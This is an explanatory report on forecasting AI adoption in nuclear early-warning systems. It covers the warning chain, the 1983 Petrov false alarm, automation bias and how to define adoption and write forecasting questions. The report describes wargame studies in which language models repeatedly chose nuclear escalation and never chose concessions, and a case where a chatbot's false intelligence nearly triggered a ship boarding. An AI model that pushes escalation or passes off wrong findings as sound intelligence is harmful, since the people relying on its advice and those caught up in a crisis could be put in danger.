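# Forecasting whether states adopt AI in strategic early-warning systems

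## How nuclear early warning works and where AI could enter it

Strategic early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and reporting it to national leaders. It depends on satellites, radars and the centres that process their data. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the orders. The systems of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) differ greatly. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from a US think tank, describe sprawling American and Russian networks that date from the Cold War and a much simpler Chinese one, which China can modernise without working around old hardware.

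Computers have sorted warning data for decades, but militaries now want artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data to do some of the same work. Most of what they are doing is secret, so outsiders have to estimate from public evidence whether a particular state will adopt AI. To do that, they need to understand where in the warning process AI could be used, and why a government might want it there or keep it out.

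Conventional automation, the older kind of software, follows rules that people wrote. For example, it might raise an alert if a heat signal passes a set level and the object flies on a ballistic path. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that such software works reliably in predictable settings but often badly in situations its designers did not foresee. A learning system gets its rules from examples, through an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs fit recorded signals. It can pick up patterns that nobody could write down as a rule, but it may fail on inputs unlike its examples, and an adversary can craft inputs that fool it. Its reasoning is also hard to trace. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, counts this as the main reason for caution, because operators who cannot see why a system reached its answer have little basis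 for challenging it.

### From launch to order

The American sequence is the best documented, so suppose that a missile rises from a silo somewhere and the United States is watching.

Infrared sensors on satellites pick up a rocket's heat and pass the data to ground centres in near-real time. Rule-based software compares the signal with preset thresholds and raises an alert when it crosses one. Other things also give off or reflect heat, and a learning system could help first by removing this noise. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) adds two uses: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and spotting odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest it is broken.

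American procedure calls for at least two independent kinds of sensor to detect a missile, a principle called dual phenomenology. The second is usually a ground-based radar, which can detect the missile only once it has climbed above the horizon, some minutes after the satellites do. Radars already use algorithms to separate warheads from other objects, and a learning system could do more of this sorting, known as track classification. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, to reduce false tracks.

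The next step is attack assessment, the judgement of whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is aimed. The United States has a dedicated system for this, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which pulls the raw feeds together. Conventional software then calculates trajectories, impact points and the time left before each weapon arrives. Learning systems could add fusion, the combining of many unlike sources into one picture, and the Pentagon is publicly seeking it. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, closed bidding on its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation on 24 September 2026. The unit wants AI that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports and shows the result within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Each alert should carry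 a confidence score and suit workflows in which an analyst approves each step, workflows that a person only supervises, and fully automated ones.

The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented it as a missile-defence project for operators who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. But Saltini and colleagues point out that most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and a tool that tracks missiles for one purpose produces information that matters for the other.

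If the alarm passes assessment, it goes to a command centre such as the National Military Command Center. Senior officers check it against further sources and, if it still seems credible, bring the president into a conference call. Conventional decision-support software, which sorts information or proposes options without making the decision, already lays out response options and their consequences for the people on the call. A learning system could summarise thousands of reports into a page, or draft new options as the situation changes. Saltini and colleagues expect both uses, though they infer this from official documents and research partnerships because the programmes are classified.

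In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elsewhere a committee may decide, such as India's Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, or Pakistan's National Command Authority. After a decision to launch, software composes an authenticated order within moments, and radio transmitters and relay aircraft carry it to silos, bombers and submarines. AI could play a modest role at this stage, mostly by finding a working route for the order when an enemy is jamming or destroying the others.

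All of this has to happen within the missile's flight time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. For hypersonic glide weapons, it puts the window at under ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. The leader gets only part of that time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 10, and sending the order to the crews and launching their missiles takes 8. That leaves 12 minutes, and finding the leader and connecting the call takes up some of that time.

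The last part of that sum matters only to a state that intends to fire before the incoming warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, allows nuclear retaliation based on warning data alone, before any enemy weapon has exploded. It is attractive because missiles in fixed silos may not survive a first strike, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the output of sensors and software. A state that is confident its submarines or mobile launchers would survive can wait for an explosion to confirm the attack, so a false alarm is much less dangerous for it.

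### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the command centre that received Oko's data, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain. He thought the odds that it was real were about even, and he called headquarters to report a malfunction instead.

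He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. According to Messmer, Petrov doubted the alert because an American first strike would hardly consist of five missiles and because the system was new and little tested. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellites had measured a flash of light, but the software displayed a conclusion, "missile strike". A display that reported only the flash would have left the interpretation to the officer, though it would have added a step.

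Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack. His report would have begun the sequence described above, but several people and a second kind of sensor still stood between it and an order to strike. The Soviet leadership was unusually fearful that year, though, and nobody can say how the later steps would have gone.

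### Would AI lower the risk or raise it?

Optimists and pessimists about AI in early warning both cite Petrov. Optimists blame a sensor failure and argue that better software would have recognised the sunlight. Pessimists emphasise that Petrov overruled a system that reported an attack with high confidence, and they doubt that the next officer would do the same.

The optimistic case for AI is that software that filters noise, classifies tracks and detects faulty sensors should produce fewer false alarms. Technical faults have caused several of the nuclear false alarms on record. The software should also work faster than people do, which would leave more of a missile's flight time for thought. Horowitz and colleagues have many concerns about automation but accept that it could reduce accidents and allow more time in a crisis. Messmer agrees that longer decision times could greatly reduce the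 danger of escalation by mistake.

But people also tend to give up their own judgement to a machine they have come to trust, which is called automation bias. The best military evidence comes from Iraq in 2003, when American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing but accepted wrong signals from their automated radar, and Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight-simulator experiments, people using very good but imperfect automation also miss problems that it fails to flag, and follow it even when their training suggests that the aircraft is in danger. Requiring a person to authorise an action, known as keeping a human in the loop, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. People can also trust machines too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they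 lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, and an officer who has seen a few false alerts may dismiss a real one.

Nazir and Imtiaz argue that learning systems will make the bias worse. Petrov knew how Oko worked and how it might fail. An official given a 94% launch probability by a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct has much less basis for questioning it. The argument seems right for opaque models, but not necessarily for other designs. DIU's solicitation requires transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help if bidders can deliver it.

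Training data are the harder problem. Horowitz and colleagues observe that there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a learning system could at best report that something is out of the ordinary. Messmer adds that peacetime data may mislead in a crisis. The problem is smaller for classifying a track, because militaries have recorded many missile launches, in tests and in wars, that a system could learn from. They have no such examples for judging whether a track means war.

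The Soviet computer program VRYAN is an example of what can go wrong at that second task. The KGB built it to track the balance of forces and warn leaders when the United States was nearing decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what the leadership already believed, and its output then confirmed the leadership's fears. This happened during the same war scare as the Petrov incident. VRYAN was not a learning system, but the fault lay in its inputs, so newer software given similar reports would have the same problem.

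If software shortens assessment by three minutes, the leader may get three more minutes to decide. Or the military may plan around the faster assessment and expect a faster decision, especially when the other side's weapons are arriving sooner too. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design they call default-to-delay, in which unusual inputs automatically slow the process down. A state that can absorb a first strike could accept the delay, but one that relies on launch on warning would be giving up the option it built the system to protect. Such a state is therefore the least likely to accept the design, even though it needs it most.

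The same difference shapes how a state would tune its software. Lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials have worried more about missing a disarming strike. Better software could therefore reduce false alarms in one country and increase them in another that sets it to catch everything. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to take greater risks with automation the more it fears losing its ability to retaliate, which still looks sound. In 2019 they also expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to bring machine learning into nuclear operations. That prediction looks less accurate now, at least for the sensor end of the chain, given what the Pentagon is trying to buy.

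Apart from any gain in accuracy, a state might automate to make its nuclear threats more credible. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that handing the launch to a machine makes the threat more credible, since the machine does not weigh the consequences. They tested this on British members of parliament and members of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others that people would. According to the summary of results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would fire, and the parliamentarians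 9 points more likely to favour backing down.

These effects are modest and not fully consistent, since the parliamentarians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. The experiment also told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to persuade rivals who could not inspect the code and would suspect a bluff. Bluffing matters for forecasting because, although states usually have reasons to hide what they do in NC3, a state that wants to frighten an opponent has a reason to announce automation it does not have. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built a semi-automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, and kept quiet about it.

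Language models raise a different worry because they would most likely be used to prepare the summaries and options that reach a leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because the simulation's random accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

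The most widely repeated figure, 95%, is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that starts with alerts and posturing. The AI Frontiers commentator took it to mean that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" that often. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the figure correctly in its title.

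*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much less escalation in a different test. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists and asked each question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The difference in format probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, while Payne's models faced an opponent that kept retaliating, which is closer to a crisis but also closer to a game that someone has to win. Neither study had a human control group or tested early warning.

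The inconsistency of the answers may be the benchmark's more telling result for decision support. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model whose recommendation changes from run to run is a poor adviser, whichever option it tends to favor.

The AI Frontiers commentator thinks most of this misses the point because no leader will ever hand over such a decision. In this view, elected politicians trust their own judgement too much and would lose office for proposing it, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Militaries also have little need for it, because AI helps them find moving targets in a fast conventional war, while nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from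 the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Payne takes a similar view on handing over the decision. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary on Payne's work from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation.

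The argument about leaders is persuasive for the decision itself, and several governments have made pledges to that effect, but it is much weaker for the earlier steps in the warning process. The Patriot crews acted on what the machine showed them without ever choosing to defer to it, and a president on a conference call at minute fourteen would be doing the same. Adoption is also far more likely at those early steps, where the software looks like a better filter and no politician has to defend it.

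### What a probability forecast is

A probability forecast can address whether a given state will take those steps by a given date. It assigns a number between 0 and 100% to a statement that will turn out true or false. Forecasters are judged on their record over many questions. About one in five of the statements they rate at 20% should come true, so a 20% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. Three terms recur in this work, and the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

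Resolution criteria are written rules that specify which facts, from which sources and by which date, settle a forecasting question. "Will France use AI in early warning by 2030?" has none, so two honest readers could disagree about the answer indefinitely. One possible set of criteria would count the answer as yes only if, by 31 December 2030, the French defence ministry publishes a statement that a system already in service uses software trained on data to classify missile tracks.

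A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. If 5 of the last 20 new warning systems entered service on the date first announced, a forecast that the next one will be on time should start near that base rate of 25%, even if the contractor promises to meet the date.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more likely an indicator is if a state is adopting AI than if it is not. Suppose that 60% of adopting states would publish a contract for missile-tracking software, and that 20% of other states would publish one for other reasons. The ratio is 3, so the contract is useful but far from conclusive evidence of adoption. If both groups were equally likely to publish one, the ratio would be 1 and the contract would not be evidence either way. Petrov reasoned similarly about the five missiles his warning system reported, since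 a faulty satellite could plausibly produce that warning but a real first strike was unlikely to use so few missiles.

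## Deciding what counts as adoption

In September 2025, two informed publications gave nearly opposite accounts of whether AI was already part of nuclear command and control. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan probably agrees with Mishra and Reiner on most of the facts, but they count the rule-based software that identifies missile launches as AI, and he evidently does not.

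The question "Will state X adopt AI in early warning?" can't be answered until the person asking decides which technique counts as AI, which system must use it, what function it must perform, what stage of adoption it must reach, and what role its output must play in the human decision.

### A definition in five parts

Software counts as AI if it learned its rules from recorded or simulated data. This includes neural networks and simpler models, such as decision trees built from examples. A tracking program that updates its estimate of a missile's position with each radar return is conventional automation, because people wrote its equations.

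Labels are a poor guide to whether a system is rule-based or uses machine learning. Mishra and Reiner discuss rule-based missile warning under the heading of traditional machine learning, and they describe expert systems both as deterministic programs and as programs that improve with experience. Marketing is even vaguer. Saltini and colleagues quote the maker of the AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar advertising software with "more precise target discrimination", which could describe either kind of system.

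Using software that stopped learning before it entered service should still count as adoption. Shanahan knew of no evidence that anyone had fielded a truly self-learning system, and a warning centre has good reason to freeze a model after testing it. A definition that required continued learning would exclude nearly every system worth forecasting.

"NC3" is too broad a term to define the system, and its meaning varies. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American term covers the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to managing the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, many of which have nothing to do with warning. A better test is whether the system's assigned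 job includes detecting a missile attack on the state and reporting it to national leaders. Where such a system has a public name, as Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment does in the United States, the question should use it. For North Korea or Pakistan, the question will have to describe the system's job instead. A system that meets this test counts even if it also serves conventional forces.

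The functions follow the warning sequence: removing noise from sensor data, raising alerts, classifying tracks, fusing sources and assessing attacks. A state can use learned software for one of these functions and leave the rest unchanged, so adoption should be judged separately for each. Strictly speaking, decision support comes after warning, but the table below includes it because leaders would see its output alongside the warning. It should have its own question.

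The stages of adoption are research, contract, testing, fielding and routine reliance. During testing, the software processes real or simulated data, but nobody on duty acts on the result. Fielding begins when crews on duty receive the software's output. Routine reliance means that crews could no longer do the job in time without the software. A headline that a military "is using AI" may refer only to a contract. Fielding is the sensible threshold for adoption because it is the first stage at which a software error can affect a real alert.

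States can also abandon AI systems they have adopted. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the Pentagon called in March 2026 for the removal of Anthropic's AI from military operations within six months, and an internal memo suggested that its uses included nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. A question should therefore specify whether fielding a system at any time before the deadline counts as adoption, or whether the system must still be in service on that date.

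The role of the output is the hardest part to define. "Human in the loop" is too vague. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers, and that some may have in mind a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene but whose approval it does not need. The two roles can also blur in practice. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risk in NC3, warns that automation bias can turn a person who decides into one who merely observes. Nobody outside the command centre could see that change, so a definition has to rely on the written procedure.

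Under a written procedure, learned software could:

- change the data before anyone sees them,
- offer a result beside the conventional one,
- supply the only result that people see,
- or act unless someone stops it.

Any of these counts as adoption as long as the output reaches the people who judge the attack or changes what reaches them. A question about human control should specify the role it means.

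Under this definition, a state has adopted AI in early warning once learned software cleans, flags, classifies, fuses or assesses data that on-duty crews receive in a system assigned to detect missile attacks and report them to national leaders. The table shows what each function would look like at each stage. A state can be at different stages for different functions. The United States, for example, had a contractor developing learned track classification in 2024 and was still taking bids for a learned fusion tool in 2026.

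| Function | Research | Contract | Test | Fielding | Routine reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | A laboratory trains a filter on recorded sensor data | A ministry orders a filter for a warning radar or satellite | The filter runs beside the old one, unseen by crews | Crews work from the filtered signal | Crews no longer have the unfiltered signal |
| Raising alerts | Researchers compare learned detectors with fixed thresholds | A firm builds a detector for a warning centre | The detector logs alerts that nobody acts on | Crews must respond to its alerts | The centre switches off the old thresholds |
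| Classifying tracks | A laboratory trains a classifier on past launches | A firm builds a classifier for a warning radar | Crews compare its labels with their own in exercises | Its labels appear on the duty officer's screen | Crews pass its labels on without a separate check |
| Fusing sources | A study combines infrared and radar recordings | A ministry orders a fusion tool for warning data | The tool replays past launches | Duty officers see the fused picture | The fused picture replaces the separate feeds |
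| Attack assessment | Researchers train a model on simulated attacks | A ministry orders a tool that estimates whether an attack is real | The tool scores simulated attacks in exercises | Officers receive its estimate during a live alert | Procedures set a deadline that only the tool can meet |
| Decision support | A laboratory tries models on crisis scenarios | A ministry orders a tool that drafts options | Staff use it in exercises | Its summary reaches a leader's advisers in a live alert | Advisers stop preparing a version of their own |

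### The definition IST and Metaculus used

The best-known attempt to forecast this subject made most of these choices explicitly. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which IST and the forecasting platform Metaculus put questions to forecasters with excellent track records. One question was whether the United States and China would each have integrated an artificial neural network into NC3 by 1 January 2028, judging by credible public reporting up to 1 January 2038.

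The network had to be an "essential component", though older systems could work alongside it or check its results. It also had to perform one of these functions: planning or optimising missile trajectories; selecting, prioritising or optimising targets; de-noising; modulation (encoding a message onto a radio wave); or anti-jamming. AI used in wargaming did not count.

Much of this is well drafted. An engineer can tell whether a program is a neural network, but no one can do the same for "AI". The list prevents disputes over cases such as a chatbot that handles a missile unit's paperwork. Excluding wargaming also matters, because militaries can try out almost anything in a game, and a single report of one could otherwise have settled the question.

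But five of the eight functions concern where a state's own missiles fly and what they hit. Modulation and anti-jamming belong mostly to communications, so de-noising is the only item with an obvious place in early warning. The list omits track classification, fusion, decision support and, most importantly, attack assessment. It would therefore count a network that adjusts an outgoing missile's flight path but not one that classifies an incoming attack as real and aimed at the state's missile silos. The project covered NC3 as a whole, so it was right to include targeting. Omitting attack assessment is harder to defend in a project about escalation, because a machine's mistake would do the most damage there.

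Someone reading the list broadly could still include some of this by treating track classification as a kind of de-noising, since both remove false signals. It would then be unclear what the list covers.

The 2022 wording counts only neural networks, so it could also miss some adoption. Mishra and Reiner report that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A small decision tree trained on past launches fits that preference better than a deep network does, so a cautious military might well start with a technique that the wording excludes.

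"Essential component" is the weakest phrase. The wording allows a network to count even if an older filter beside it can do the job alone, so "essential" must mean something like "part of the working system". Readers could still disagree about whether a network that only cross-checks the older filter qualifies. The forecasters thought this kind of arrangement most plausible, with AI used in a limited way for de-noising or trajectory planning while conventional systems run in parallel. They also noted that use inside a subcomponent would be harder to confirm than a larger integration. Their estimates, 20% for the United States and 15% for China, are therefore weak evidence about the use of AI in attack assessment.

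Asking whether crews on duty receive the software's output avoids the word "essential". It also fixes the adoption stage, which "integrated" leaves open.

### Hard cases

**Rule-based warning software** does not count. If it did, the Soviet Union would have adopted AI in early warning by 1983, since Oko was already partly automated, and there would be nothing left to forecast for the older nuclear powers. Excluding this software does not imply that it is safe, as the Petrov incident shows. An algorithm that picks a single alert threshold by fitting it to recorded launches would produce learned software under the definition, although few people would call it AI. A question writer can exclude such cases by also requiring that an official source describe the software as machine learning.

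**A network that cleans a radar signal** counts as adoption once crews work from its output. Unlike a better antenna, it discards part of the signal. Su and colleagues warn that greater reliance on AI could produce false negatives as well as false alarms, and if the filter removes a warhead's signal as clutter, no later step will receive it. The officers who assess the attack may not even know that the radar data has passed through a learned filter. This kind of adoption belongs in the first row of the table, and nobody should report it as AI judging attacks.

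**AI that protects NC3 from cyberattack** uses the right technique in the right system, but it falls outside the definition because it guards the warning without contributing to it. Software that predicts when equipment will need repair is excluded too. The 2022 list is less consistent, since it counts a network that resists jamming but not one that detects an intruder in the same communications link. Security software should count as removing noise, however, if it can cut off a radar feed that it flags as possibly tampered with by an attacker, because that changes what reaches the people who judge the attack. The same goes for software that identifies a satellite sensor as faulty and drops its readings.

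**A general military command system that also carries warning data** is the case most likely to cause disputes. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. They present it as an enhancement to early warning, but their description leaves unclear whether these sensors include the satellites that watch for missile launches. Such a system should count if switching off the learned software could change the attack assessment. Outsiders cannot run that test, so a forecasting question needs documentary evidence instead, such as an official source that names missile warning among the data the learned software processes. Without that condition, almost any large military data platform would qualify.

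**The Chinese ship of spring 2026** is the most troubling case, and the definition leaves it out. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated through the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the account CNN's four sources gave of how the report came about.

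An analyst at US Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

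The chatbot's technique qualifies, and so would the role of its output, since people nearly acted on it. But the chatbot was not part of a warning system and was not looking for a missile attack, so the incident is not evidence that the United States has adopted AI in early warning.

The incident still matters a great deal for escalation. A few months earlier, Shanahan had warned of this kind of risk, saying that language models used outside NC3 could influence assessments that ultimately shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. He called the integration of AI into such nuclear-adjacent systems "all but certain". The incident also shows that adoption can skip stages, because an analyst can use a general-purpose chatbot without a ministry first ordering a special tool. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying what such tools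 produce. Someone who mainly worries about a war that starts from bad intelligence should ask about language models in intelligence reporting, in a separate question from early warning.

### Broad or narrow

A broad definition would count any AI, including rule-based software, in anything connected to NC3. The United States already meets this definition, since simpler forms of AI are now used in early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. A broad definition also admits evidence that has little to do with early warning. Saltini and colleagues think the integration of cutting-edge AI is probably under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, but those laboratories do not run the warning network. A 99% forecast on a question this broad would be correct but uninformative.

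A narrow definition has the opposite fault. Suppose it requires official confirmation that a state routinely relies on learned software for attack assessment. Suppose also, with purely illustrative numbers, that the state has a 40% chance of reaching that point by 2035, and that if it does, there is only a 5% chance that anyone outside learns of it in time. The question would then have a 2% chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who gave it a low probability would almost certainly score well, but a "no" would lower a sensible estimate of whether the state had really adopted the software only from 40% to about 39%.

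How broadly to define adoption depends partly on the state. A fairly broad definition is informative for a government that has only recently begun to build early warning, because it may be unclear whether that government uses machine learning anywhere in the process. For the United States, it is more interesting to ask whether machine learning is used in attack assessment.

It usually helps to ask about several rows of the table together, with fielding as the threshold, because the answers constrain one another. A state that has fielded learned software for attack assessment has fielded it for at least one function, so the probability for "any function" can't be lower than the probability for attack assessment. A forecaster might reasonably give 60% for any function and 15% for attack assessment (again, illustrative numbers). The difference, 45 percentage points, is the probability that the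 state will use learned software on its warning data but not to assess whether an attack is real. If the forecaster instead gave 15% for any function and 20% for attack assessment, at least one estimate would have to be wrong, whatever the state was doing in secret.

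## Writing a question that can be settled

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tests whether a question is well drafted by asking if a clairvoyant who could see the future would know for certain whether the answer was yes. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses this test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to fault questions such as "Will the US decline as a world power?" A question about AI in early warning can pass once the writer has defined adoption, because a clairvoyant could see what the crew on duty was using. The person who has to settle the question can't see this, so a question about a secret programme also has to pass a second test: two strangers, each working alone from public documents, should reach the same answer.

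Whether a forecasting question can be settled depends on how it specifies the event, the actor, the opening and closing dates, the sources that count, the treatment of conflicting reports, the adjudicator, and the default answer if no information is available.

### Four questions about a promise

In 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. On 11 November that year, Metaculus opened four questions, in very similar words, on who would make such a promise before 2024.

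- *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm…* (2021) concerned the Pentagon's periodic public statement of nuclear policy. It drew 41 forecasters, stood at 78% and resolved Yes on 27 October 2022.
- *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm…* (2021) drew 79 forecasters, stood at 1% and resolved No on 31 December 2023.
- *By 2024, will China clearly and publicly affirm…* (2021) drew 78 forecasters, also stood at 1% and resolved No on the same day.
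- *By 2024, will a nuclear-armed state other than the US, Russia, or China…* drew 77 forecasters and resolved No.

The two 1% forecasts are poor evidence of what forecasters expected in 2021, because they were the last ones made, when the deadline had almost arrived.

The No on the fourth question stands out from the other answers. On 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised in its AI strategy that British nuclear weapons would always stay under "human political control", even if it used AI in its strategic systems, and it urged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. Six weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing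 and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

In its review, published in October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France, which are nuclear-armed states other than the United States, Russia and China, had signed up to a commitment with the same core wording about three months earlier, well inside the window.

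If the American sentence deserved a Yes, the joint paper seems to have deserved one too. The reason for its No is unknown. The adjudicator may have wanted a state to speak for itself, may have read "clearly and publicly" more strictly than "explicitly", or may never have come across a working paper for a treaty conference. The American Yes may also have been too generous. The question was whether the Pentagon would affirm that only humans may make the decision, and a promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees only that a human takes part. A strict reader could have resolved all four questions No.

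A forecaster who moved to 95% after reading the joint paper in August 2022 would have scored badly despite reasoning well.

In its approval checklist, Metaculus warns moderators against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, unless those words are formal or well-defined terms, because people under pressure to make a statement tend to soften it, as diplomats routinely do.

### The event and the actor

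A question can be about an act (crews start using a tool), a document (a ministry publishes a contract), a statement, or a condition that holds on a certain date. Vague verbs leave unclear which one is meant. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, all months apart. "Adopt" is worse, because years can pass between signing a contract and fielding the system in a warning centre.

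For a secret programme, the question writer also has to choose between asking about adoption itself and asking about a proxy, something visible that tends to accompany it. A question about a proxy is easier to settle but may not capture what the writer wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research group Rethink Priorities, calls a question misaligned when its literal wording differs from its intended meaning, and accepts a proxy if it provides substantial information about the thing itself.

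The four Metaculus questions do poorly by that standard if the aim is to forecast AI in early warning, because they ask about pledges. A government can promise that people will authorise any nuclear strike and still put machine-learning software in every radar it owns. The British promise explicitly allows for this. *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, by Aird and Aldred, lists all four questions as relevant forecasts in its discussion of AI in nuclear command, next to the idea of promoting a norm against it. Pledges are tempting to ask about because they are public and because governments' approach to AI in nuclear weapons has centred on keeping a human in the loop, as described in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

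Some questions can resolve Yes too easily. One example is whether the United States will "confirm that it uses AI in its nuclear forces". In March 2026 the commander of those forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports. That would probably be enough for a Yes, though the commander was talking about analysing large streams of data and the quoted remark does not mention missile warning. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* uses terms such as "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" for this kind of mistake. A question writer can avoid it by thinking of the least interesting event that could produce a Yes and wording the question to exclude it.

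Other questions contain a hidden condition. The American question could have resolved No for two very different reasons, either because the review omitted the promise or because the Pentagon published no review before 2024. A writer who cares only about the promise should specify that the question will be annulled if no review is published in time.

A question should specify whose acts or statements count, since "Russia" might mean the president, the defence ministry, a general giving an interview or a state-owned radar manufacturer. It should also cover joint action. The fourth Metaculus question may have gone wrong because it was unclear whether a paper by three governments counted as an affirmation by each of them. Shared systems raise the same problem. Britain relies on American satellites for warning, so a question about Britain should specify whether software that the Americans run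 counts.

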